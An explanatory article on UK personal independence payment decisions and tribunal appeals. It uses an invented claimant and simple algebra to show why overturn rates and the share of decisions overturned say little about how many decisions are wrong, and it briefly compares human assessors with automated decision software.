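# What benefit appeal overturn rates teach about contesting automated decisions

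## How is a disability benefit decided and challenged?

Personal independence payment (PIP) is the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England and Wales. It helps with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability, whether or not the claimant has a job. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry responsible for benefits, decides the claims, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can eventually take it to an independent tribunal. The quarterly statistics in the DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) cover 3.6 million initial decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. When the tribunal ruled on one of these decisions at a hearing, it changed the decision in the claimant's favour 65% of the time, but these successful appeals amount to only 3% of the 3.6 million decisions.

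The 65% and 3% figures are consistent, but they have different denominators. The 65% is an overturn rate, which is the share of decisions cleared at a tribunal hearing that the tribunal changes in the claimant's favour. The 3% is the same successes as a share of everyone who had an assessment, including people who got what they asked for and people who were refused and did not challenge the decision. Politicians can quote whichever figure supports their case. In November 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments a tribunal overturns. The government's reply, in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), gave the 3%, for decisions between April 2021 and March 2026, but not the 65%.

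Neither percentage directly measures how many of the DWP's decisions are wrong. The steps between the claim form and the hearing explain why. Those steps may change. On 24 November 2026 a government-commissioned review recommended replacing PIP with a reformed benefit and a new assessment (DWP, *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*, 2026). Ministers immediately accepted two changes: a fast-track route for people with severe and well-evidenced conditions, and fewer repeat reviews for people unlikely to improve. They promised a White Paper on the rest in the new year.

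### From the form to the decision

Dawn, an invented claimant, is 43 and has had severe anxiety for years. She has no difficulty walking, but she never leaves the house without her sister because she panics and loses her way when alone, even on the road to a shop she has used since childhood.

Dawn registers a claim, and the DWP sends her a form called "How your disability affects you", known as the PIP2. If she doesn't return it, the DWP can refuse her claim, unless it has identified her as someone who needs extra support. It can also refuse the claim based on what she writes. Dawn returns the form in time. Under the question about journeys, she writes that she doesn't like going out by herself, which is true but badly understates the problem.

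Her claim now goes to an assessor, a health professional who usually works for a contractor. *Going to the PIP health assessment*, a guide for claimants from the charity Turn2us, lists the four companies that carry out assessments: Ingeus, Capita, Maximus and Serco. Which company does the assessment depends on where the claimant lives. The assessor may work from the papers alone or speak to the claimant in person, by telephone or by video. Assessors at all four companies follow the same manual, written by the DWP. *PIP assessment guide part 1* covers the process, and two further parts cover the criteria and the assessors' performance.

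The assessor uses points to score how well Dawn can carry out the twelve activities listed in the PIP rules. Ten cover daily living, such as preparing food, washing and engaging with other people, and two cover mobility. Each activity has a graded list of statements, called descriptors, about what a person can manage and with what help, and each descriptor carries a number of points. In Northern Ireland, which runs its own version of the benefit, the Department for Communities describes this step as selecting the most appropriate descriptor for each activity, based on the assessment and any other evidence. Daily living and mobility points are added up separately. For each component, eight to eleven points bring the standard rate, twelve or more bring the enhanced rate, and fewer than eight bring nothing.

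The activity that matters for Dawn is planning and following a journey. A person who needs prompting to set out without overwhelming distress scores four points. *Lapse of Judgment?* (Prager, 2025), a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, lists two of the higher scores. Someone who would find any journey overwhelmingly distressing scores ten. Someone who cannot follow even a familiar route without another person, an assistance dog or an orientation aid scores twelve.

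Dawn tells the assessor by telephone that she goes to the shop most days. The assessor doesn't ask whether anyone goes with her, and recommends the four-point descriptor. Her sister goes with her, so the twelve-point descriptor is the right one. The missing question could leave Dawn with no mobility payment instead of the highest rate.

Citizens Advice's *How the DWP makes a decision on PIP claims* explains that the assessor, a health professional, writes a report, and a DWP official then decides whether the claimant is entitled to PIP, at what rate and for how long. This official, the case manager, can weigh other evidence against the report. Dawn's form gives little detail and the report is consistent with it, so the case manager has little to weigh. The case manager adopts the assessor's points, which are too few for either component, and the DWP writes to Dawn to refuse her claim.

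### From reconsideration to the hearing

Before Dawn can appeal to a tribunal, she must ask the DWP to look at its decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. An official considers her grounds, reviews the original decision, and may grant the award, change its level or, as in most reviews, leave the decision unchanged. Some people stop here, and others stop earlier, when they receive the refusal. Attrition is the loss, at any stage, of people who could have challenged a decision.

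If Dawn carries on, she lodges an appeal with His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service, which is separate from the DWP. The appeal may still end without a hearing if she withdraws it or the tribunal strikes it out. It also lapses if the DWP changes its decision in her favour before the hearing. A lapsed appeal is a success for the claimant, but it doesn't count towards the 65% or the 3% because no tribunal has ruled on it.

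If the DWP stands by its refusal, Dawn's case goes to the First-tier Tribunal, the lowest level of the tribunal system. Under the Senior President of Tribunals' *Composition of the First-tier Tribunal* (2024), a PIP panel normally consists of a presiding judge, a registered medical practitioner and a member with a disability qualification. Mental Health & Money Advice, a British advice service, says the third member could be a social worker, nurse, occupational therapist or anyone else who understands disability. A judge may sit alone if the case raises only a question of law.

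Some panels decide on the documents without meeting the claimant, but Dawn chooses to attend. A few people sit around a table, and there is no witness box. According to *Appeal a benefit decision*, the government's guidance for appellants, she can explain her appeal and will answer questions from the judge or the experts, who are independent of government. Someone from the DWP may come to argue the other side but has no part in the decision, according to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a PIP decision*. The doctor asks Dawn to describe her last trip to the shop, step by step, and within a minute the panel has learned about the sister. Dawn has also sent a letter her community nurse wrote after the refusal, which describes the same pattern. The panel gives her twelve points and overturns the decision.

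The panel there decided the claim again, which goes well beyond checking the case manager's work. In *PD v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2021), the Upper Tribunal sent a claim back and directed a new panel to undertake "a full reconsideration of all the issues raised by the appeal". A panel can therefore consider oral and written evidence that the case manager never had. It can also reduce an award, which gives people with a low award a reason to hesitate before appealing.

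In the Upper Tribunal's *TC v SSWP (PIP)*, a case about a missed assessment, the judge allowed new medical evidence only if it related to the claimant's circumstances on or before the date of the original decision. The nurse's letter passes that test because it describes how Dawn was when the DWP refused her. If her anxiety had grown worse since then, the panel would have to ignore the change, and she would need to make a new claim.

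Panels also have advantages over officials that have little to do with intelligence. Thomas and Tomlinson, in *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*, a survey of how British government decides cases and handles challenges, observe that the state puts more resources into the tribunal stage than into first decisions. The officials who make first decisions have no legal background and typically work fast to meet performance targets. Tribunal members can question the claimant, and they know that a higher tribunal may read their reasons.

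That higher body is the Upper Tribunal, which deals with errors of law, such as a misread descriptor or inadequate reasons. Either side needs permission to appeal to it. It can replace a faulty decision or send the case back. In *GT v SSWP (PIP)* (2023), for example, the judge set aside a panel's ruling from two years earlier and ordered a new oral hearing before different members.

The Upper Tribunal's larger role is to settle what the rules mean. Its interpretations bind First-tier panels and DWP officials in later cases, so a ruling on what it means to follow a route could change thousands of awards. A First-tier decision such as Dawn's binds nobody outside the case. The courts above the Upper Tribunal can also make binding interpretations. In July 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in a case known as MM on the meaning and timing of the "social support" that some people need to engage with others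 face to face. The DWP then amended the manual for assessors, according to the change log of its *personal independence payment assessment guide for assessment providers* (2026).

Prager, a former government adviser, dislikes this arrangement and complains that Parliament wrote vague criteria and then let judges decide who qualifies. Prager also thinks that appeals have become a second route to the benefit, in which claimants bring new evidence, and that officials have little incentive to get the first decision right. Prager would have tribunals consider only whether the original decision was correct on the evidence available at the time.

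### What counts as a wrong decision

Prager's complaint depends on what "wrong" means. In the sense that matters most to a claimant, a decision is wrong if correctly applying the rules to the true facts would have led to a different result. The DWP's refusal of Dawn's claim was wrong in this sense from the day it was made, however reasonable it looked on the file. It might still have passed Prager's test. That test is a fair way to judge a case manager, who can only work with the evidence on file, but applying it to Dawn's claim would leave her without money the rules entitle her to.

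The definition refers to the true facts, which a tribunal can also get wrong because panels sometimes believe the wrong person. When a tribunal overturns a decision, that is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the decision was wrong.

Wrong decisions can come from random or systematic errors. The assessor who failed to ask about Dawn's sister may have been tired, and may have put the same question to the next claimant. That error is random because it has no common cause that would make it recur in similar cases. Systematic errors recur because they share a cause, such as a rule, a form, a piece of guidance or a program. Painkillers offer a plausible example. In September 2019 the DWP brought its manual into line with general medical opinion that the dose of a painkiller does not necessarily indicate how severe a condition is. If assessors across the country had been reading low doses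 as a sign of mild illness, they would have repeatedly underrated the same kind of claimant. The PIP2 form could also cause systematic errors. The Timms Review wants a simpler one, partly so that people can better explain conditions that come and go.

A tribunal can resolve a random error by correcting the decision under appeal. If the error is systematic, everyone else affected by the same cause still has a wrong decision, and most of them do not know it.

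All this presupposes that people can challenge a decision. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to have a decision explained, challenged and changed. Dawn had a legal right of appeal throughout, but to use it she had to understand the refusal letter, ask for a reconsideration, keep going when it failed and then face three strangers, all with the condition she was claiming for. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, the law-reform charity JUSTICE calls the route lengthy, daunting and stressful, and says that many claimants give up. It would abolish mandatory reconsideration as a separate step, so that claimants appeal directly and the appeal itself triggers the DWP's review.

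### Human assessors and software

Nobody would call Dawn's refusal an automated decision, which is one that software makes alone. Nor was it an algorithm-assisted decision, in which software advises and a person signs. A health professional chose the descriptors and an official accepted them. (The line between the two kinds of computer decision can be thin in practice, since an official with a long queue may sign whatever appears on the screen.)

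Still, the PIP process works much like a scoring program. It matches a person's messy circumstances to a fixed list of statements, adds up the points and compares the total with a threshold, hundreds of thousands of times a year. Anything missing from the list or the file cannot affect the score. Someone whose claim is refused by a computer faces the same difficulty as Dawn, who had to work out that she should have scored twelve points instead of four.

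Both also depend on people who, as Thomas and Tomlinson put it, "must consciously choose to challenge decisions". That choice depends on factors such as knowledge of the law and willingness to fight, which may have little to do with how good the decision was. Thomas and Tomlinson suggest that government should also check samples of decisions whether or not anyone objects. A random audit is one way to do this. Without some such check, an agency learns of its mistakes mainly from the people who complain, whether assessors or code made the mistakes.

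Software and human assessors make errors in different ways. Two assessors who speak to Dawn on the same afternoon may choose different descriptors, so a misunderstanding of the rules will hurt some claimants and miss others. A program with a wrongly coded rule gives the same wrong result to every claimant with the same entries on file, for as long as it runs. (Systems whose output is partly random, as is common with chatbots, are an exception.) Nearly all the errors from such a rule are systematic, and they can accumulate very fast.

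The same regularity makes a program's mistakes easier to undo. An agency that has kept its records can correct the program, run it again over every past case and list the people whose result changes, including those who never complained. The DWP can't rerun Dawn's telephone call, so it would have to pay someone to reread her file or ring her again, and then do the same for each of the others. But a rerun fixes only the mistakes in the program. If Dawn's file still records that she goes to the shop most days and leaves out her sister, the corrected software will give her four points again.

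## What can an overturn rate show about the number of wrong decisions?

Dawn's successful appeal counts as one overturned decision in the official statistics. If she hadn't appealed, the same wrong decision would have looked like a correct refusal that the claimant accepted. Counting successful appeals therefore misses wrong decisions that people don't challenge, and the undercount grows with every stage at which people drop out.

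### The figures from decision to hearing

The DWP links each decision that followed an assessment to any later reconsideration and appeal. It does this separately for initial decisions and for award reviews, in which it looks again at an existing award on a planned date or because the claimant has reported a change. The table covers decisions from January 2021 to December 2025 and challenges to them up to March 2026. The reconsideration percentages exclude requests that claimants withdrew.

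| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Decisions that gave or continued an award | 54% | 93% |
| Reconsiderations requested | 710,000 (20%) | 300,000 (12%) |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that lapsed | 19% | 45% |
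| Overturn rate (share of decisions cleared at a hearing) | 65% | 80% |
| Appeals as a share of all decisions | 7% | 4% |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing, as a share of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

Appeals against award reviews succeed more often than appeals against decisions on new claims, but the tribunal overturns a smaller share of all review decisions. Which kind of decision the DWP handles worse therefore depends on which measure is used. Reviews leave most people with an award, so fewer of them have a reason to complain. Those who lose money they were living on probably have more reason to appeal than people who never had it.

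The bottom row will rise a little. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that social security appeals disposed of in April to June 2026 were 37 weeks old on average. Reconsideration comes before an appeal, so hardly any decision from late 2025 could have reached a hearing by March. At the end of June, 129,000 social security and child support cases were open, 63% more than a year earlier. The tribunal has so far overturned 2% of the initial decisions made in 2024–25, and the DWP warns that figures for recent periods could increase as more appeals finish. The DWP will publish its next figures on 15 December.

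The Ministry of Justice counts appeals by the date the tribunal finishes them, whatever the date of the original decision. For April to June 2026, the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* gives overturn rates of 67% for PIP, 45% for universal credit (the main benefit for people on low incomes), and 60% for all social security and child support cases together. The PIP rate includes appeals about award reviews. Averaging the DWP's 65% and 80%, weighted by the number of hearings behind each, also gives about 67%, so the two sources are consistent, although they cover different periods.

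### Adding up every changed decision

The 3% of initial decisions overturned at a hearing leaves out people who succeeded earlier. Reconsideration changed the award for about another 3% of initial decisions (16% of roughly 700,000 requests), and lapsed appeals add a little over 1%. In total, the DWP or the tribunal changed roughly 7% of initial decisions after a challenge, or about a quarter of a million.

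The 7% figure is not the error rate, because it omits wrong decisions that nobody challenged and those that were challenged but that neither the DWP nor the tribunal corrected. It also omits nearly all the mistakes in claimants' favour, because few people appeal to have their benefit reduced.

The true share of wrong decisions could also be lower than 7%. Officials and tribunals sometimes change correct decisions, which adds to the total without revealing an error. The total also counts some decisions twice, because a claimant who gets the standard rate at reconsideration can then win the enhanced rate on appeal. The errors missing from the 7% probably outnumber these extra entries, but that is a judgment about how people behave, which the statistics don't establish.

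A much larger total comes from *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right first time* (Latimer, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which calculated that one claimant in five had their decision changed in 2019/20. They added 92,200 changes at reconsideration to 59,400 successful appeals and divided by about 780,000 initial decisions. But the 92,200 seems to come from the DWP's general count of reconsiderations, which includes those about award reviews, while the 780,000 covers initial decisions only. Latimer and colleagues also report that reconsideration changed 158,000 awards after initial assessments in the seven years to March 2020, and it is unlikely that 92,200 of those came in the last year. Wrong decisions at award reviews matter as much as wrong initial decisions, but a rate that counts them must also include award reviews in its denominator.

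### Concessions and late withdrawals

An overturn rate covers only the appeals that reach a hearing, so it changes when the DWP makes different choices about which appeals to defend.

Suppose 100 people appeal and 70 of them would win at a hearing. If the DWP defends every case, its overturn rate is 70%. If it concedes 40 of the 70 good cases in advance, the tribunal hears the other 60, finds for 30 claimants, and the overturn rate is 50%. The same 70 people get their money, and 40 of them get it sooner. The DWP has improved its overturn rate by 20 percentage points without making a single better initial decision. (It has also done those 40 people a favour, so this is a trick one might want it to play more often.)

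Benefits and Work's *Astonishing number go from PIP zero to double enhanced*, an article on a website for benefit claimants, reports that 25,600 PIP appeals lapsed in 2023–24 and that the tribunal overturned 34,400 decisions. The lapsed appeals were conceded before a hearing, so the overturn rate for that year leaves out more than two fifths of the successful appeals.

The share of appeals that lapse has also changed a great deal. For initial decisions, it fell from 37% in 2020–21 to 17% in 2024–25, according to the DWP. In March 2025 the minister Stephen Timms told the UK Parliament that the PIP overturn rate was 67% and had been stable since the second quarter of 2021/22. Appellants' chances could still have changed over that time. If the tribunal hears every appeal that doesn't lapse and finds for the claimant in 67% of them, claimants win 79% of appeals when 37% lapse and 73% when 17%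 lapse. These figures are only rough, because the calculation ignores withdrawals and the two series use different dates. On the same rough basis, counting lapsed appeals as wins raises the 65% for initial decisions to about 72%, and the 80% for award reviews to about 89%.

Withdrawals, by contrast, lower the overturn rate when they are counted as hearings. The Ministry of Justice used to record some appeals that claimants withdrew, or that the tribunal struck out, on the day of the hearing as cleared before the hearing. From the April to June 2026 edition of the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, it counts them as cleared at a hearing, and it has revised its figures back to April 2023. This adds cases to the denominator but no wins. If a tribunal finds for 67 claimants out of 100, and five people who withdrew that morning are added to the count, the overturn rate drops from 67% to 64% even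 though the panels' decisions are the same.

The ministry does not say how much the change affected the real rate, and it added some missing cases from the Cardiff region at the same time. The previous edition of the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, which used the old basis, also gave 67% for PIP, so the effect was probably small. However, the two quarters contain different appeals.

The overturn rate also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Benefits and Work reports that 4,900 of the 34,400 people who won at a hearing in 2023–24 had no award before it and were awarded the enhanced rate of both components. Each of them counts the same as someone who moved up one rate on one component.

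### How selection shapes the rate

Even with perfect bookkeeping, an overturn rate would suffer from a selection effect, the distortion that arises because appealed decisions are not a random sample of all decisions. A little algebra shows how large it can be. To keep it short, suppose that every appeal reaches a hearing, and define five quantities:

- *e* is the share of all decisions that are wrong.
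- *a* is the chance that a claimant appeals against a wrong decision.
- *b* is the chance that a claimant appeals against a right decision.
- *s* is the chance that the tribunal changes a wrong decision when it hears one.
- *f* is the chance that the tribunal changes a right decision when it hears one, which is a mistake by the tribunal.

Wrong decisions that reach the tribunal make up *e·a* of all decisions. Right decisions make up (1−*e*) of the total, so those that reach the tribunal make up (1−*e*)*·b*. The sum of the two is everything the tribunal hears. It changes a fraction *s* of the wrong ones and a fraction *f* of the right ones. Dividing what it changes by what it hears gives:

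**overturn rate = [*e·a·s* + (1−*e*)*·b·f*] / [*e·a* + (1−*e*)*·b*]**

Two invented agencies each make 100,000 decisions. At both, 2% of the people who get a right decision appeal, and the tribunal changes 90% of the wrong decisions it hears and 10% of the right ones. The careful agency gets 10% of its decisions wrong, and 30% of the people it wrongs appeal. The careless agency gets 30% wrong, but only 10% of the people it wrongs appeal, perhaps because its letters are hard to understand.

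| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals against right decisions | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Wrong decisions changed by the tribunal | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Right decisions changed by the tribunal | 180 | 140 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 65% |
| Overturned, as a share of all decisions | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Share of wrong decisions that appeals correct | 27% | 9% |
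| Wrong decisions left standing | 7,300 | 27,300 |

The careless agency makes three times as many mistakes as the careful one and leaves almost four times as many people with a wrong decision. Yet both agencies can truthfully say that the tribunal overturns only 3% of their decisions. Their overturn rates differ by five points, about as much as a change in counting rules or concessions might produce.

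None of these inputs is an estimate for PIP, but the same algebra can be applied to the real PIP figures. Suppose again that the tribunal changes 90% of wrong decisions (*s*) and 10% of right ones (*f*). If *q* is the share of the decisions heard that were wrong, the overturn rate is *q·s* + (1−*q*)*·f*. Setting that rate to 65% gives *q* = (0.65 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 69%. The tribunal overturned 3% of initial decisions. If those were 65% of the decisions it ruled on, it ruled on about 4.6% of all initial decisions. The wrong decisions that reached a ruling were therefore 69% of 4.6%, or about 3.2% of all initial decisions.

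That 3.2% is the product *e·a*, and the published figures can't be used to separate *e* from *a*. The error rate would be 3.2% if every wrong decision had reached a ruling, about 13% if a quarter had, and about 32% if a tenth had. Wrong decisions that the DWP corrected at reconsideration or by conceding the appeal count here as never having reached a ruling, so a low *a* may partly reflect errors that were corrected earlier. More detailed statistics about hearings won't separate them either, because *a* depends on people who never came to a hearing. Someone has to check decisions that nobody challenged, for example through a random audit.

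The odds that a decision before the tribunal is wrong equal the odds that any decision is wrong, multiplied by *a/b*. If people with wrong decisions are five times as likely to appeal as people with right ones, the odds of error are five times as high at the tribunal as in the whole caseload. For the PIP figures, about 31% of all decisions would be wrong if the ratio were 5, about 13% if it were 15, and about 4% if it were 50.

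Overturn rates can still show whether an agency's error rate has changed if everything else stays the same. If the careful agency halves its errors, from 10% of decisions to 5%, its overturn rate falls from 60% to 45%. But other things do change. If the agency makes the same decisions but an advice charity persuades half the people with hopeless cases not to appeal, *b* falls from 2% to 1% and the overturn rate rises to 72%. A newspaper that reported this rise as a collapse in standards would be wrong, because the only change was that fewer people brought hopeless appeals.

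The 22-point gap between the overturn rates for PIP (67%) and universal credit (45%) calls for the same caution, because it could have several causes. Officials may decide universal credit claims more accurately. The two benefits also involve different disputes and different people, and a tribunal may learn more from hearing someone describe how they cook a meal than from hearing an argument about income.

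### Which disputes reach judgment?

Legal scholars had already found this problem in the civil courts, where the great majority of disputes settle before trial. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein asked which disputes end in a judgment.

When a pedestrian sues a driver, the court holds the driver liable if the driver's degree of fault is above a certain line. Each side estimates that fault with some error. If the driver ran a red light at twice the speed limit, both sides expect the pedestrian to win, so they agree a sum and save the cost of a trial. If the pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus without looking, both expect the driver to win, so the pedestrian drops the claim or settles for little. They go to trial only if the pedestrian is much more optimistic than the driver about the pedestrian's chances. If both sides have the same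 amount at stake, the difference between their estimates of those chances, multiplied by that amount, has to exceed what they would save by settling.

Disagreements that wide mostly arise in cases close to the line, where a small misjudgment can lead the two parties to expect opposite verdicts. These cases are also about equally likely to fall on either side of the line. Priest and Klein concluded that, when both parties have the same amount at stake, the share of trials that plaintiffs win tends towards 50% as the parties' estimates become more accurate. This holds whether most drivers are careful or reckless. It also holds if the court moves the line to favour pedestrians, because the parties learn about the new rule, settle the newly obvious cases and go to trial over a new set of doubtful ones.

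PIP appeals don't fit this pattern. Claimants won 65% of hearings about initial decisions and 80% of those about award reviews, and the overall PIP rate has stayed near two thirds for years. One reason is that the DWP cannot bargain as a driver's insurer can. The rules fix the amount of each award, so an official may not offer Dawn half the mobility payment to drop her appeal. The DWP can concede an appeal, which serves some of the same purpose as settlement in the model, but it has less reason to weigh its chances carefully because it wouldn't have to pay damages if it lost.

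The claimant's position is different too. Dawn pays no tribunal fee, but appealing means months of waiting and a good deal of distress, which may deter a person with an excellent case. She has never appealed before and has little idea of her chances, while the DWP sees tens of thousands of appeals a year. Steven Shavell's 1996 paper *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* showed that win rates no longer tend towards 50% when one side knows more than the other.

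Priest and Klein allowed for unequal stakes, and in their model the side with more to lose wins more than half the trials. Dawn has far more to lose in her appeal than any official does, so a rate above 50% fits their model, but it fits equally well with a DWP that is poor at spotting which appeals it will lose. The 50% prediction therefore has little use here, and it would be a mistake to read 67% as "17 points worse than normal". Their argument that both parties' expectations filter the cases before any judge sees them does apply to benefits, so a win rate cannot describe the disputes that never reached a judge.

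### Ministers' 3% and campaigners' two thirds

Governments of both parties have used the small share of all decisions that are overturned to put the high overturn rate at appeal in context. In July 2018 a minister told the Commons that claimants had appealed against 9% of PIP decisions since the benefit began and that 4% of all decisions had been overturned (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2018). In a later exchange, reproduced in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*, the minister Tom Pursglove accepted that the overturn rate was high but said that it must be seen in the context of all decisions, of which the tribunal had overturned 4%. The MP Kerry McCarthy replied that he was being "very selective in his use of statistics". Timms's answer of March 2025 gave both the 67% and the 3%, which is the fairest way to present the figures.

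The tribunal does overturn only 3% of PIP decisions, but that figure is reassuring about the quality of decisions only if we assume that everyone who didn't appeal had no reason to. The careless agency could offer the same reassurance while leaving 27,300 wrong decisions uncorrected out of every 100,000 it made.

The denominator also lowers the percentage, because 54% of the decisions in it gave the claimant an award. If every decision that the tribunal overturned had been an outright refusal, between 6% and 7% of refusals would have been overturned, about double the figure that ministers quote. The true share is lower, because some successful appellants already had a smaller award. Ministers have previously published the percentage for refused claims. Benefits and Work's *Just 8% of disallowed PIP claims overturned at appeal* reports that it was 5% in 2014/15 and peaked at 9% in 2016/17.

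A DWP spokesperson made a weaker claim that is easier to defend, in a statement quoted by Disability Rights UK, a charity run by disabled people: "For the majority of PIP claims, we get decisions right." If the tribunal is as accurate as assumed above, this is true as long as a person with a wrong decision is a little more than twice as likely to reach a hearing as a person with a right one. That seems likely enough. But the support for the claim comes from an assumption about who appeals, and even the careless agency could make the same claim, since it gets 70% of its decisions right.

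Campaigners tend to make the opposite mistake and treat appealed decisions as representative of all decisions. The article from Disability Rights UK also quotes a critic who calls the number of overturned decisions "proof that the system is broken". In PoliticsHome's *Scope responds to new PIP quarterly tribunal stats*, the chief executive of the disability charity Scope says that a success rate of over 65%, in a quarter with more than 17,000 hearings, shows that the PIP assessment is flawed. It may well be flawed, but a good assessment could produce the same percentage if most appeals came from the few people it judged wrongly.

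Reading Welfare Rights' *PIP Project Report* goes further and concludes that 84% of the DWP's decisions not to support people were unlawful. Of 407,000 appeals between April 2013 and September 2022, the DWP conceded 65,120 and the tribunal decided 276,760 for the claimant, which together make 84% of the appeals. Applying that figure to all refusals assumes that people wrongly refused are just as likely to appeal as people rightly refused (*a* equals *b* in the formula), so that errors are as common among appealed refusals as among the rest. If people wrongly refused are even modestly more likely to appeal, the real share is lower, possibly much lower.

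Benefits and Work more carefully infers that many claimants who didn't appeal would have won, because the tribunal had overturned only 8% of refusals but over 70% of claimants who appealed were successful. "Many" is probably right, since even the careful agency leaves 7,300 wrong decisions uncorrected in every 100,000. But the 70% success rate doesn't apply to people who didn't appeal. About 7% of them have a wrong decision at the careful agency and about 28% at the careless one, compared with more than 60% of those who do appeal at either agency.

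Campaigners would have a stronger case if they claimed only that the DWP is bad at recognising which of its disputed decisions are wrong. Before each of these hearings, the DWP had made a decision, reconsidered it, and had the chance to concede the appeal. It stood by its decision each time, and the tribunal then disagreed with it in about two cases out of three. If the tribunal is usually right, the DWP often fails to recognise its mistakes even after months with the claimant's objections. Among the initial decisions of 2021 to 2025, that failure has already affected about 100,000 people, and it would be just as serious if every decision that nobody appealed were correct.

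## Does an overturned decision mean the assessor was wrong?

The tribunal disagrees with the DWP in about two of every three PIP hearings, but it can do so even when nobody assessed the claimant badly. Dawn's assessor did make a mistake, because asking who goes with her to the shop would have changed her score. But suppose a man keeps falling, and a month after the DWP refuses his claim, a neurologist finds the cause and writes that he must have been unsafe on his feet for at least a year. The panel awards him points because of that letter. The refusal was wrong from the start, but the letter was written too late for any assessor to use it.

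Sometimes the claimant knew the deciding facts, but nobody else learned them until the hearing. A woman who writes with difficulty and gives one-word answers on the telephone may say much more to a doctor who asks her to describe getting dressed, one garment at a time. Whether her assessor was at fault depends on what a competent interviewer could have learned from her in the time allowed.

A panel can also change a decision without new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a man cooks his own dinner and then has to lie down for an hour. The assessor thinks he can cook to an acceptable standard, and the panel thinks he can't. One of them has misjudged the case, but not necessarily the assessor.

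An appeal can succeed for several of these reasons at once. Dawn won because her assessor had left out a question, her nurse had written a letter, and a doctor on the panel asked her to describe a trip to the shop. Statistics that allow only one reason per appeal will leave out the other two.

### The reasons judges give

In July 2012 tribunal judges began using a drop-down list to record the main reason they overturned each decision. DWP's *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal hearings* (2012) analyses the first 28,111 successful appeals. Most concerned employment and support allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. Judges attributed 40.5% to "cogent" (convincing) oral evidence from the claimant, 15.1% to a different conclusion on substantially the same facts and 8.1% to new documents. They gave no reason for 35.7%. Oral evidence accounts for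 63% of the appeals with a recorded reason.

In only 97 appeals, or 0.3%, the judge's chosen reason was a significant error in the medical report that the DWP had relied on. That figure gives little idea of how often assessors had missed something, because a judge could pick only one reason and the list had no entry for a report that left out something important. A judge who had just listened to Dawn would probably have chosen oral evidence.

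For PIP, the DWP takes the reasons from the tribunals' decision notices. It gave these figures to the UK Parliament in February 2024 and warned that the data are unpublished and may change.

| Main reason for overturning a PIP decision | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral evidence | 75% | 50% | 43% | 26% | 37% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 56% |
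| New documents | 6% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Other | 4% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

Since 2020, the most common reason for overturning a decision has been that the panel drew a different conclusion from much the same facts. Rightsnet (2022), a website for welfare rights advisers, pointed out that this reason's share of overturned decisions grew after the DWP changed its approach in 2019 and gave officials more time to contact claimants for further evidence. This could be a partial success, even though it looks like a failure. If officials phone claimants, learn what a panel would have learned and change those decisions themselves, the appeals that remain will mostly be disagreements about judgement.

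The counts behind the percentages give this reading some support. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of decisions overturned because of oral evidence fell from 26,200 to 11,800, while the number overturned on the same facts rose only from 24,600 to 26,100. However, the pandemic disrupted hearings in 2020, which could also explain much of the fall. The share of decisions overturned on the same facts had also risen from 13% in 2015 to 36% in 2018, before the DWP changed anything.

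An official can learn from a drop-down list entry that oral evidence mattered, but not what the claimant said. Judges therefore tried writing short summaries of their reasons. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reports that the trial covered ESA appeals at four venues for eight weeks from 10 June. Parallel Parliament's *Sheila Gilmore* (2013) records the Labour MP asking ministers when they would evaluate the trial. The wider rollout of summary reasons began in March 2014. In a later exchange, also on Parallel Parliament, the justice minister Shailesh Vara said the DWP would give judges feedback on how it had used the summaries, but the government planned no formal evaluation. Gilmore replied that the summaries had little point unless the DWP used them to make better decisions.

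The DWP can also get information from its presenting officers, who argue its case at hearings and can hear the claimant. But they attended only 30% of PIP hearings in 2023–24, according to figures reproduced by Prager, so for most hearings the DWP has only the decision notice and the reason it gives. In January 2024 a minister told UK Parliament that presenting officers give feedback case by case and only locally. Officials do identify trends and pass them on to assessors, but the DWP had no plans to compile and publish the feedback. When asked in 2026 what share of tribunal hearings its officers had attended since 2023, the DWP said that finding out for all benefits would cost too much, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

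### Is an appeal a second assessment?

Prager's complaint that appeals have become "a parallel assessment process" rests partly on how government divides the costs. The DWP makes the decision, the Ministry of Justice runs the tribunal and the Treasury pays for any resulting award, so no department bears the full cost of an inaccurate refusal. Prager would narrow the test to the evidence the DWP had, require a year of medical records and exclude evidence more than five years old.

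Panels do assess claims again, as Dawn's did. Whether that is a defect depends on why the panel came to understand the claimant better than the DWP had.

New documents were the main reason for only 1% of the PIP decisions overturned in 2023, so stricter rules about documents would change few results. The narrower test would not obviously affect the 56% in which the panel reached a different conclusion from substantially the same facts, because a panel confined to those facts could disagree just as much. It would mainly affect the 37% that claimants won through oral evidence.

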